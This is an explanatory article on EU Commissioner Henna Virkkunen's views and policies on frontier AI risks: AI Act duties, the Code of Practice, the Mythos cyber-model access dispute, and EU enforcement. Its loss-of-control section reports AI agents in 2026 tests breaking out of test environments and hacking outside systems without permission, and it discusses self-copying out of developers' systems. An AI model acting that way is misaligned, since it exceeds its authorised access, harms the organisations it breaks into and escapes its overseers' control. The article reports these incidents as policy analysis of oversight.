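# Henna Virkkunen on the systemic risks of frontier AI

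## Virkkunen's role and the EU's rules on the most capable models

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician who has been the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy since December 2024. The Commission is the EU's executive body, which proposes European laws and enforces some of them. According to her official profile, the European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen*, she held three ministerial posts in Finland and spent ten years in the European Parliament before taking her current job, which runs to 2029 and includes digital and frontier technologies, border protection and internal security. When the Commission's president gave her the portfolio in September 2024, Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* likened it to the portfolios of Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton in the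 previous Commission. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, answers to her.

That makes Virkkunen the EU politician most directly responsible for addressing a group of dangers that many AI researchers consider the most serious. The most capable models, often called frontier models, could help someone attack computer networks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. People could also lose the ability to direct, correct or stop such a system. Her views on these dangers have to be drawn carefully from her own words, because other people wrote most of the EU's documents about them.

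### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few and sets conditions for others, such as software that sorts job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. These models are covered separately because each one forms the basis for many later systems, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

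The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to products built on the models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely event can still count if the harm would be severe enough.

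The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways for a model to fall into the class. A model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model of equivalent capability or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. To avoid a dispute over each new release, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

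A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, operations, which is well over the threshold. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation. The Commission can therefore change the threshold without a new law.

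Once a model is classified, its provider has four duties. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so nobody could fine providers for ignoring them during the first year.

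The maximum fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act has a higher maximum, €35 million or 7% of turnover, for banned uses of AI. Press reports have sometimes given larger figures than Article 101 does, including a Reuters report, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), which put the top of the range at the maximum for banned uses. Articles 51 and 101 show no change from the European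 Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to simplify the Act.

### The 2024 hearing

Commissioners need Parliament's approval, and Virkkunen faced its industry and consumer committees for more than three hours on 12 November 2024. In the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024), AI comes up throughout, mostly as something Europe lacks. She wanted the EU to become an "AI continent", promised start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers within her first 100 days, and said she would see the AI Act "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation".

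Virkkunen mentioned general-purpose models only once in her answers, when the chair of the legal affairs committee asked how creators and AI companies should deal with each other. On copyright, she replied that providers of such models must respect the wishes of rights-holders who opt out of having their work used. She spoke repeatedly of "systematic risk", but always about online platforms, in connection with addictive algorithms, illegal goods and disinformation. In that context, the phrase comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which she had helped to negotiate as a member of Parliament.

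The dangers of AI that she did describe came from particular uses, such as software that might decide who gets a job, a university place or a bank loan. She noted that some systems had turned out to discriminate. The Irish member Michael McNamara asked how she would keep existing foundation models (another name for general-purpose ones) from stifling innovation, and whether the AI Office would enforce the Act transparently. In reply, she talked about the bans due in February 2025 and the stricter rules for high-risk uses, but did not discuss the models. She told him she wanted to encourage industry and the public sector to use AI because "in most cases there is no risk".

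Virkkunen came closest to discussing the misuse of advanced AI in her opening statement, when she said that technologies Europe develops, "such as AI or quantum, cannot be used against us". She proposed stopping technology from leaking to "countries of concern". Her concern there was rival states getting European technology, rather than what a widely available model might let anyone do. She also said a lot about cybersecurity, particularly about hospitals and the Chinese equipment in Europe's mobile networks, but did not connect it with AI models that can find and exploit software flaws.

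It is debatable how much can be inferred from this, because no member asked her about catastrophic risk and her portfolio is so wide that she also had to answer questions on parcels, migration and sports piracy. The only relevant figure she gave was for the AI Office's staff, which numbered 70 and was due to reach 130 the following year.

In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, the written answers she sent Parliament the month before, Virkkunen responded to a direct question about reconciling AI innovation with safety. She denied that the two conflict, writing that "trust and excellence in AI are two sides of the same coin". On this view, the Act's guardrails help European AI to sell, and her priority was to apply them on time and predictably. She did not say what should happen if a safety measure slowed a model's release.

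She also discussed human control in her answers, but in a military setting. She promised to seek binding international agreements on "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of defence systems, and ruled out EU defence-industry funding for lethal autonomous weapons that choose human targets without substantial human oversight. A commander may choose to hand a decision to a machine. AI researchers use "loss of control" for a different problem, in which people find they can no longer correct or stop a system, though nobody chose to give up control.

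A reporter who followed both exercises heard the same broad themes in each. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* listed investment in research and drastic cuts in bureaucracy among her priorities. It also said she had struggled to reassure members that she could stand up to the big American platforms. That judgement is the reporter's impression and concerns platforms rather than AI models, but the account of her priorities matches the transcript.

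### From the Paris summit to the final Code

The law's four duties are broad, and a company told to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk may not know which risks count or how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice is meant to answer both questions. Independent experts drafted the voluntary code with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil-society groups. A provider that signs it gets a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's duties.

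Virkkunen was due to present the unfinished Code at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to the European Commission's advance notice, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen participates in AI Action Summit* (2025). The Commission's staff stressed that the Code would set out risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced models over their whole life, and that it added no obligations to those already in the Act. Most of the rest of her programme concerned growth, with a workshop on supercomputing centres for AI, a visit to a start-up incubator in Paris, and meetings with ministers and business leaders. The notice does not quote her, so it reveals little about her own opinions, though it is a fair guide to how the Commission wanted to present her that week.

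The Code's third draft, in March, drew a protest from people who had negotiated the law. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of Parliament had written to Virkkunen, alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Two of the seven had already left Parliament. Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's governments in the negotiations as a Spanish minister, also signed.

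A model's capability or reach decides whether the stricter rules apply to it. Once they apply, the negotiators argued, the law requires the provider to look for every kind of harm in the Act's definition, which names fundamental rights and society as a whole. They thought the drafters had confused the test for choosing models with the list of harms to examine, and so had cut the list short. They said the shortened list might miss, for example, a provider that adopted extreme political positions or a model that made election manipulation easier. They asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did not correct this.

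The Act's text supports the negotiators more than the drafters. The drafters had some basis, since the Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and quite weak models can discriminate or spread falsehoods. But the same definition explicitly mentions rights, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) lists disinformation and harmful bias among the possible systemic risks.

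The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A signatory writes down in advance how it will identify and measure risks and what level it will accept, tests the model against those criteria, adds safeguards where needed, and reports the results to the AI Office. Every signatory must examine four risks:

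- CBRN misuse, including help that makes such weapons much easier for a malicious person to obtain or use.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale or sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of important decision-makers.

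That list does not include rights or democracy. Signatories must, however, follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, and the categories they have to consider include fundamental rights and society as a whole. The negotiators thus won back a requirement to look for such risks, though each company keeps considerable say over which ones it identifies. Harmful manipulation covers part of their concern about elections but little of their concern about discrimination. Signing remains voluntary, but under Article 101 the European Commission takes commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

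In the announcement, Virkkunen endorsed the Code as a step towards advanced models that are safe and transparent as well as innovative, and invited all providers to sign it. Eight days later the Commission adopted guidelines on which companies the duties cover. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) described them as part of a broader package of guidance. Under the guidelines, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. Foo quoted Virkkunen as saying that the guidelines supported "the smooth and effective application of the AI Act". In both July statements she reassured companies about compliance rather than discussing the dangers, which the documents covered.

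### CBRN misuse

Virkkunen's 2024 hearing and written answers contain nothing about AI and CBRN weapons, although the Code obliges every signatory to test for CBRN misuse. She came closest when she listed AI and biotechnologies among the critical technologies that need risk assessments to protect Europe's economic security. She was writing about dependence on foreign suppliers, and did not suggest that one technology might make the other more dangerous.

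The AI Act recital that mentions disinformation and bias also names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and notes that a model might lower the barriers to developing a weapon. The Act's negotiators settled that wording before Virkkunen became a commissioner, and the Code's drafters built on it. By endorsing the Code, she accepted CBRN misuse as something her officials would have to supervise. But other people wrote these texts, so they do not show how likely she thinks such misuse is or how she would rank it against a cyber attack.

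## Cyber risks: the Mythos dispute and the July 2026 action plan

Virkkunen has said much more in public about cyber attack than about CBRN misuse, largely because of one model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it described as better than most people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations a preview so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase among the mainly American recipients, and notes that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences in the same way.

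Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, so it mattered who got the model first. A bank that finds a vulnerability first can patch it before criminals develop an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to break in.

### Months without access

The Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. On 11 May its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said officials had already had "four or five meetings" with the company. OpenAI was by then sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, George Osborne, the former British chancellor leading the discussions for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer it.

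Schaefer reported two explanations for Anthropic's reluctance. Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, thought Anthropic might also want only the best outside testers and little risk of leaks. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with a record of testing models. If Law was right, the Commission could address part of the problem by building up its own expertise.

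Members of the European Parliament called for urgent action in a committee debate on 6 May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with them, citing short notice. The same month, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools, and wanted access for ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity.

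Virkkunen spoke about the new models in a plenary debate on 19 May. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, she accepted that they were lowering the barriers to sophisticated attacks and that vulnerabilities were coming to light "at an unprecedented rate". She expected more such models from other parts of the world. But she insisted that European law "already provides us with the legal framework and operational tools needed". She promised a list of actions within weeks and said she was "prepared to consider" more if necessary.

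Agence Europe translated its report from French, so Virkkunen's exact words may have differed. In the headline of AgenSIR's *EU Parliament*, she says AI "poses unprecedented risks", but the article quotes her only on the "unprecedented speed" at which people can now identify weaknesses. This narrower claim matches Agence Europe's account.

Among the members who spoke, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, wanted Europe to obtain Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible", while Elena Kountoura, of the Left group, said that models with offensive abilities "must not be freely accessible without supervision". Neither report quotes Virkkunen on access to Mythos itself.

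### The June offer and the US order

Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations were testing the model. Before ENISA could start, the EU had to set up a secure way of using Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides still had to agree terms.

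Before they did, Anthropic said on Friday 12 June that the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend Mythos 5 and another powerful model, Fable 5, for national security reasons. Virkkunen responded on social media the following Monday, writing that "Europe represents an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*. She said Europe would remain "a trusted partner" and called for cooperation on powerful new models, which she described as "a shared global challenge".

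The Commission had already said over the weekend that it was assessing the practical consequences for European users, and it warned that measures against the risks of advanced AI "should not be discriminatory against partners". In the remarks AFP carried, Virkkunen and the Commission objected to a restriction that treated Europe as part of the danger, but neither disputed that the models might be dangerous enough to restrict.

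Virkkunen also said the dispute "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged the "swift adoption" of a package of measures to reduce dependence on American and Asian technology. The Commission had presented that package on 3 June, before the order, so she was using the dispute to support an existing policy.

On 1 July the Commission said Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". It promised to step up the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US government had lifted its controls by 7 July, when Virkkunen presented her list of actions.

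### Virkkunen's case on 7 July

The list had become the Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said that advanced AI can create exploits "in just minutes or hours", at a fraction of what human experts cost. On the grey market, where brokers trade flaws that the software's makers may not know about, a major vulnerability can sell for more than €1 million, whereas AI needs only computing power. She warned that such flaws, once weaponised, can endanger infrastructure and the society that depends on it.

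Her point about speed is well supported. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that, according to American security agencies, Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within a few hours. ENISA also warned in November that AI was shortening the time attackers need (Euronews, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency*, 2026). Her cost comparison is weaker. A grey-market price reflects what buyers will pay for secrecy as well as the cost of finding the flaw, and Virkkunen gave no figure for the cost of computing. Costs may well have fallen steeply, but her example does not show by how much.

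She also called AI "a strategic enabler of cyber resilience" and said existing tools can already help organisations manage vulnerabilities, detect threats and respond to incidents. However, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them, which favours attackers. A hospital with access to a model like Mythos might find a thousand flaws and still lack the staff to install the patches.

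Virkkunen's first priority was that models with strong cyber capabilities "must be safe" and that "Europeans must have access to use them". The Commission wants both because, according to the plan, it expects open-source models to catch up, which would put similar abilities within criminals' reach. On that view, holding a model back delays criminals' access to such abilities, and the delay is most useful to defenders who can use the model to repair their systems. But each additional user is another possible source of leaks or misuse, and Virkkunen did not say in her remarks how many users would be too many.

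She told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to Tar (2026), in *EU cybersecurity, AI action plan focuses on implementation, not new legislation*. Her reason was that the EU already had "robust legal and policy foundations" and now had to use them. Besides the AI Act, she relied on three laws:

- The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for important organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport and health.
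- The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the financial sector.
- The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to build security into hardware and software and to deal with flaws throughout a product's life.

She particularly pressed member states to implement NIS2. That is a sensible reply to a call for more law, because a government that has not yet applied the current rules would hardly be safer with new ones. It is less convincing on timing, since the Cyber Resilience Act will not apply in full until 11 December 2027. *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of her appearance in Parliament by the trade association European Outdoor Group, reports that she also asked members to move quickly on two existing Commission proposals, a revision of the Cybersecurity Act and the Digital Omnibus.

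### What the plan would do

The plan contains nine main actions, and Virkkunen told Parliament that work on seven would begin in the autumn. Three of the nine deal most directly with testing advanced models and getting access to them.

The first is an EU capacity to evaluate AI models, which the Commission wants running in 2027. Most of the leading external organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, so the Commission will invite bids to set up a European one. It must cover cybersecurity and could also give early warning of risks in other fields such as biotechnology. It would measure what a model can do and how well the provider's safeguards work. It would not certify that a model complies with the law, but its findings could reach the AI Office, because signatories of the Code of Practice must hand over any external evaluations they have.

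That link to the regulator may deter some companies. Bertuzzi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with the UK's institute because it has no regulatory power. Virkkunen said that under the AI Act providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, but technology companies dispute whether the rules apply before launch, Bertuzzi reported.

The blueprint for structured access is due in the last quarter of 2026. Structured access means deciding who may use a restricted model, and on what terms. Companies such as Anthropic currently make those decisions themselves, often without explaining their criteria. The Commission and ENISA would suggest criteria for different kinds of user, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and add security conditions to limit misuse. They also want providers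 to tell them early about planned access programmes.

After the events of June, the Commission also wants the blueprint to set out what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government cuts off access to a model. The Commission will separately explore whether the EU and its member states could buy access jointly. The blueprint will be guidance, and the Commission states in the plan that this guidance will not create new obligations for providers.

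ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to open a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Organisations could use it to test a model on tasks such as scanning for flaws or responding to an attack, including on simulated copies of critical systems. They would have to arrange their own access to the model and pay their own costs. The platform could therefore help a power company learn to use a model safely, but not if the model's provider had refused it access.

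Other actions address fixing flaws, which is slower work. A pilot campaign, also due in the last quarter of 2026, would match the maintainers of important open-source software with sponsors who can offer staff or AI tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix flaws.

### Recommendations and dependence

Bertuzzi wrote that Brussels had "little to offer beyond recommendations" and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* also noted that the plan has no legal force. The day before the plan appeared, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) had urged the EU to invest in AI defences and reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models.

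The Commission answers the first complaint by saying that the binding rules are in the laws the plan builds on. Besides fining a provider, the Commission can now require it to reduce risks or have its model withdrawn from the EU market. These are real powers over unsafe models, but they do not oblige an American company to supply a restricted model to a European bank, which was much of what the Mythos dispute was about. Withdrawing a model would also take it away from the defenders Virkkunen wants to equip.

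Virkkunen did not deny Europe's dependence, but said it "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security. She said that building its own frontier models would be expensive, but that "the cost of not building them will be even higher". The action plan states more cautiously that this cost "may be even larger". Neither she nor the plan estimated the cost of not building them.

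The Commission expects European frontier AI to require hundreds of billions of euros, far more than the sums already committed. The Record compared that estimate with €200 million from two EU research and technology programmes and €100 million for strategic defence technology, and noted that Meta alone was expected to spend about $125 billion on capital investment in 2026. Virkkunen acknowledged that public money would not be enough. She hoped a new European equity fund would attract private investors, but the Commission was still consulting governments about it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of Parliament, argued in the debate that Europe depends on others primarily for the infrastructure behind AI models, rather than for the models. If so, Europe would need the computing facilities to run a European model as well as the money to develop one.

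### ENISA's access and the blueprint

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Bertuzzi's July report that the agency already had it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement of 1 July. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of its release on 3 September. Access to Mythos had taken five months from Anthropic's first announcement, and ENISA still did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

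The Next Web presented this as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as intended. That seems generous, because ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and obtained Mythos only after long negotiations. The Commission's new powers may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether they or the pressure from Parliament made any difference.

Virkkunen returned to the subject that month at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. Axios' *EU tech chief* reported that the EU was working on a framework for pre-deployment testing and access for trusted partners. It quoted her as saying that the EU was "working for that blueprint" and "continuing to discuss also under G7, especially with our partners". In the July plan, the blueprint covers access, while the separate evaluation capacity covers testing before release. Axios may have conflated the two,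 or the project may have grown. Her reference to the G7 fits her argument in June that Europe and the United States should handle such models together.

As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the blueprint, which is due by the end of the year. For now, each provider decides by its own criteria which Europeans may use a restricted model.

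## Loss of control: Virkkunen's answers to the 2026 AI agent incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had accessed outside systems without permission during tests. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction.) OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's had got into three organisations' systems. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public and that officials had yet to decide whether to follow up formally.

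Loss of control is one of the four risks listed in the Code of Practice, but Virkkunen had seldom discussed it in public before the disclosures. They came days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and they concerned models in testing, whereas the AI Act mostly regulates products on the market.

### What she had said about agents

Agents became common only after lawmakers had finished the Act, so well before July people were asking Virkkunen whether it covered them. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that she replied on 16 April that it did, "mainly" because agents have elements of general-purpose AI systems. The Act's transparency rules for generative AI also apply to them. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI *system* is a product built on a general-purpose *model*. The duties on systemic risk fall on the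 model's provider, so the law deals with an agent's most serious risks mainly through the model inside it.

She went further in June at Web Summit Rio, a technology conference in Brazil. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) paraphrased her as saying that the Act needs no update for agents because it is technology-neutral and its provisions on generative AI and risk mitigation already apply. Axios added that the law could still fall behind what the latest agents can do.

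Virkkunen's officials were more tentative. Bertuzzi noted that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks, and on a help page for companies the European Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The Commission had also invited bids for technical help, including with evaluating the safety and security of agents. This doesn't contradict Virkkunen, because a broad duty to mitigate risk can cover a technology before the regulator knows what good mitigation looks like. But a company would have learned little about how to contain an agent from hearing that the Act covered agents.

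Also in June, she was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She replied that from August, "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory". According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which reported her reply, 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

### The start of enforcement and the Yle interview

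The Commission announced the start of enforcement on 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure. In a statement quoted in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), Virkkunen welcomed a step towards AI that people and businesses "can understand and trust". The new team consisted of 38 extra people for the AI Office. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) quoted her warning that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". This was much stronger than any warning in her 2024 hearing, although she did not say which risks she meant.

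The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) was more specific. It mentions "AI acting outside human control" as a risk that had recently drawn public attention, and notes that general-purpose models can be used in agents.

Virkkunen discussed the subject in an interview with the Finnish public broadcaster Yle. Anadolu, the Turkish state news agency, reported it on Tuesday 25 August. The interview probably took place the day before, since Borak (2026), in *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*, dated matching remarks about hostile actors to that Monday.

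Anadolu's English and Turkish reports differ on how high Virkkunen ranked loss of control. In the English report, which The Express Tribune carried as *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026), the EU considers it "one of the most serious security risks". The Turkish report, *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*, gives the same ranking in its first paragraph, but two paragraphs later calls loss of control the most serious security threat relating to AI. Both rankings could be true, because loss of control might be the most serious danger from AI and still be only one of several grave threats to the EU's security. But both reports paraphrase her, so the weaker claim, which appears in both, is the safer reading.

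The best-known line from the interview is similarly ambiguous. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she said, adding that it was a risk to keep taking into account. In the English report, "it" seems to mean loss of control. In the Turkish report, the line directly follows a remark that some people are ready to use AI maliciously, so she may have meant that she was not afraid of those people. She then called for continuous assessment and monitoring of models, including after they enter the market.

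According to the Turkish report, she also recalled that some models had recently left their test environments and harmed cybersecurity, and said people must keep oversight at every stage of technological development. She called international cooperation the most important protection against threats from AI. She argued for EU law partly on the grounds that companies elsewhere take account of it, so Europe helps "to set the standards for AI".

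### The first information requests

That same week the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Virkkunen confirmed this to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August). She would not name the companies, but said some developers of the most advanced models had received formal requests for information. Others had not, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

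The questions covered three subjects. The first was digital and physical security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies would stop humans or an AI from stealing a model. An AI that copied itself out of its developer's systems would be a clear case of lost control, because the developer could no longer switch off every copy. The second subject was how much access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The third was how companies monitor a model's use after release.

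Reports disagree about who received what:

- Euractiv described safety requests to some leading developers, and separate copyright requests to more than 30 companies.
- Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and how they train their models.
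- An AFP report in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also gave a total of more than 30, with questions mostly about safety and copyright.
- A Reuters report in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) had more than 30 companies receiving safety questions in late August and copyright questions later.

Euractiv's account is the most reliable because it came from an interview with Virkkunen in the week the requests went out, and it explains the other accounts. The spokesman's figure seems to combine two sets of letters. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, most or all of them about copyright, and required a smaller group, whose size Virkkunen did not give, to answer questions about safety. Reuters' order of events cannot be right if Euractiv was already describing both sets on 26 August. Reuters also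 gave the 7% maximum fine for banned uses of AI, which does not apply here.

Virkkunen's later remarks fit this reading. On 9 October she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That description is unlikely to fit more than 30 companies. She told Reuters the same day that Chinese companies had also received requests.

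OpenAI and Anthropic were apparently among the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had judged the documents the companies handed over voluntarily to be insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October match those she gave Euractiv in August, so these were probably the same requests.

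### Global rules, and a Europe "well equipped"

In the last weekend of August, Virkkunen wrote on LinkedIn that the goal was for AI in Europe to be "developed, released and used safely and transparently". Two weeks later, after a Dublin conference on children's online safety, she said she saw a real need for global rules on AI, according to Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish report of 11 September that drew on Politico. She pointed out that in the EU, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their models, while no similar rules apply worldwide.

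The same report mentioned that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. It did not quote Virkkunen on that estimate, and she does not appear to have given her own. She has treated loss of control as a security problem for regulators to manage and has not publicly discussed whether it could threaten humanity's survival.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen opened the meeting and, Constantin reported, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The experts told her that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported. They also said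 that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews.

In an interview with Reuters that day, Virkkunen said that the safety of very capable models was a hot topic internationally and that "we in Europe are well equipped for that". The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quotes her as explaining that "the AI Act covers the whole life cycle of these models". She rejected some technology companies' complaint that the law was already out of date. Dunya News reported her as saying that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring.

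Five days later she was back in Dublin for the International AI Summit, where she said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She added the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

Her case is reasonable as far as it goes. Lawmakers could not have listed in 2024 everything an agent might do in 2026, so they required companies to look for and reduce large-scale risks of any kind. The regulator can now demand answers and test models itself. A new law written around the July incidents would take years to negotiate, and by then the agents would be different.

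Her call for global rules is, however, an admission that EU law has limits. An agent tested in California can break into a European company's systems even if its developer never offers the model in Europe. The Act gives the Commission influence over developers that want to sell there, including most of the leading ones, but not over every laboratory whose mistakes could affect Europe.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

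Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Both July incidents happened at that stage, according to Euronews. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes during development.

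The exclusion in Article 2 has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The exception fits the July incidents poorly, because an agent that breaks out of a simulation ends up in the real world without anyone having set out to test it there.

Other provisions support Virkkunen. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as its release and use. Companies must also tell the Commission once they know that a model they are building will be among the most advanced, according to the Commission's help pages. This requirement would be odd if the law did not cover what happens before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its main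 pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Signatories of the Code agree to manage risks throughout that cycle, including before release. Virkkunen's phrase "whole life cycle" closely follows this wording.

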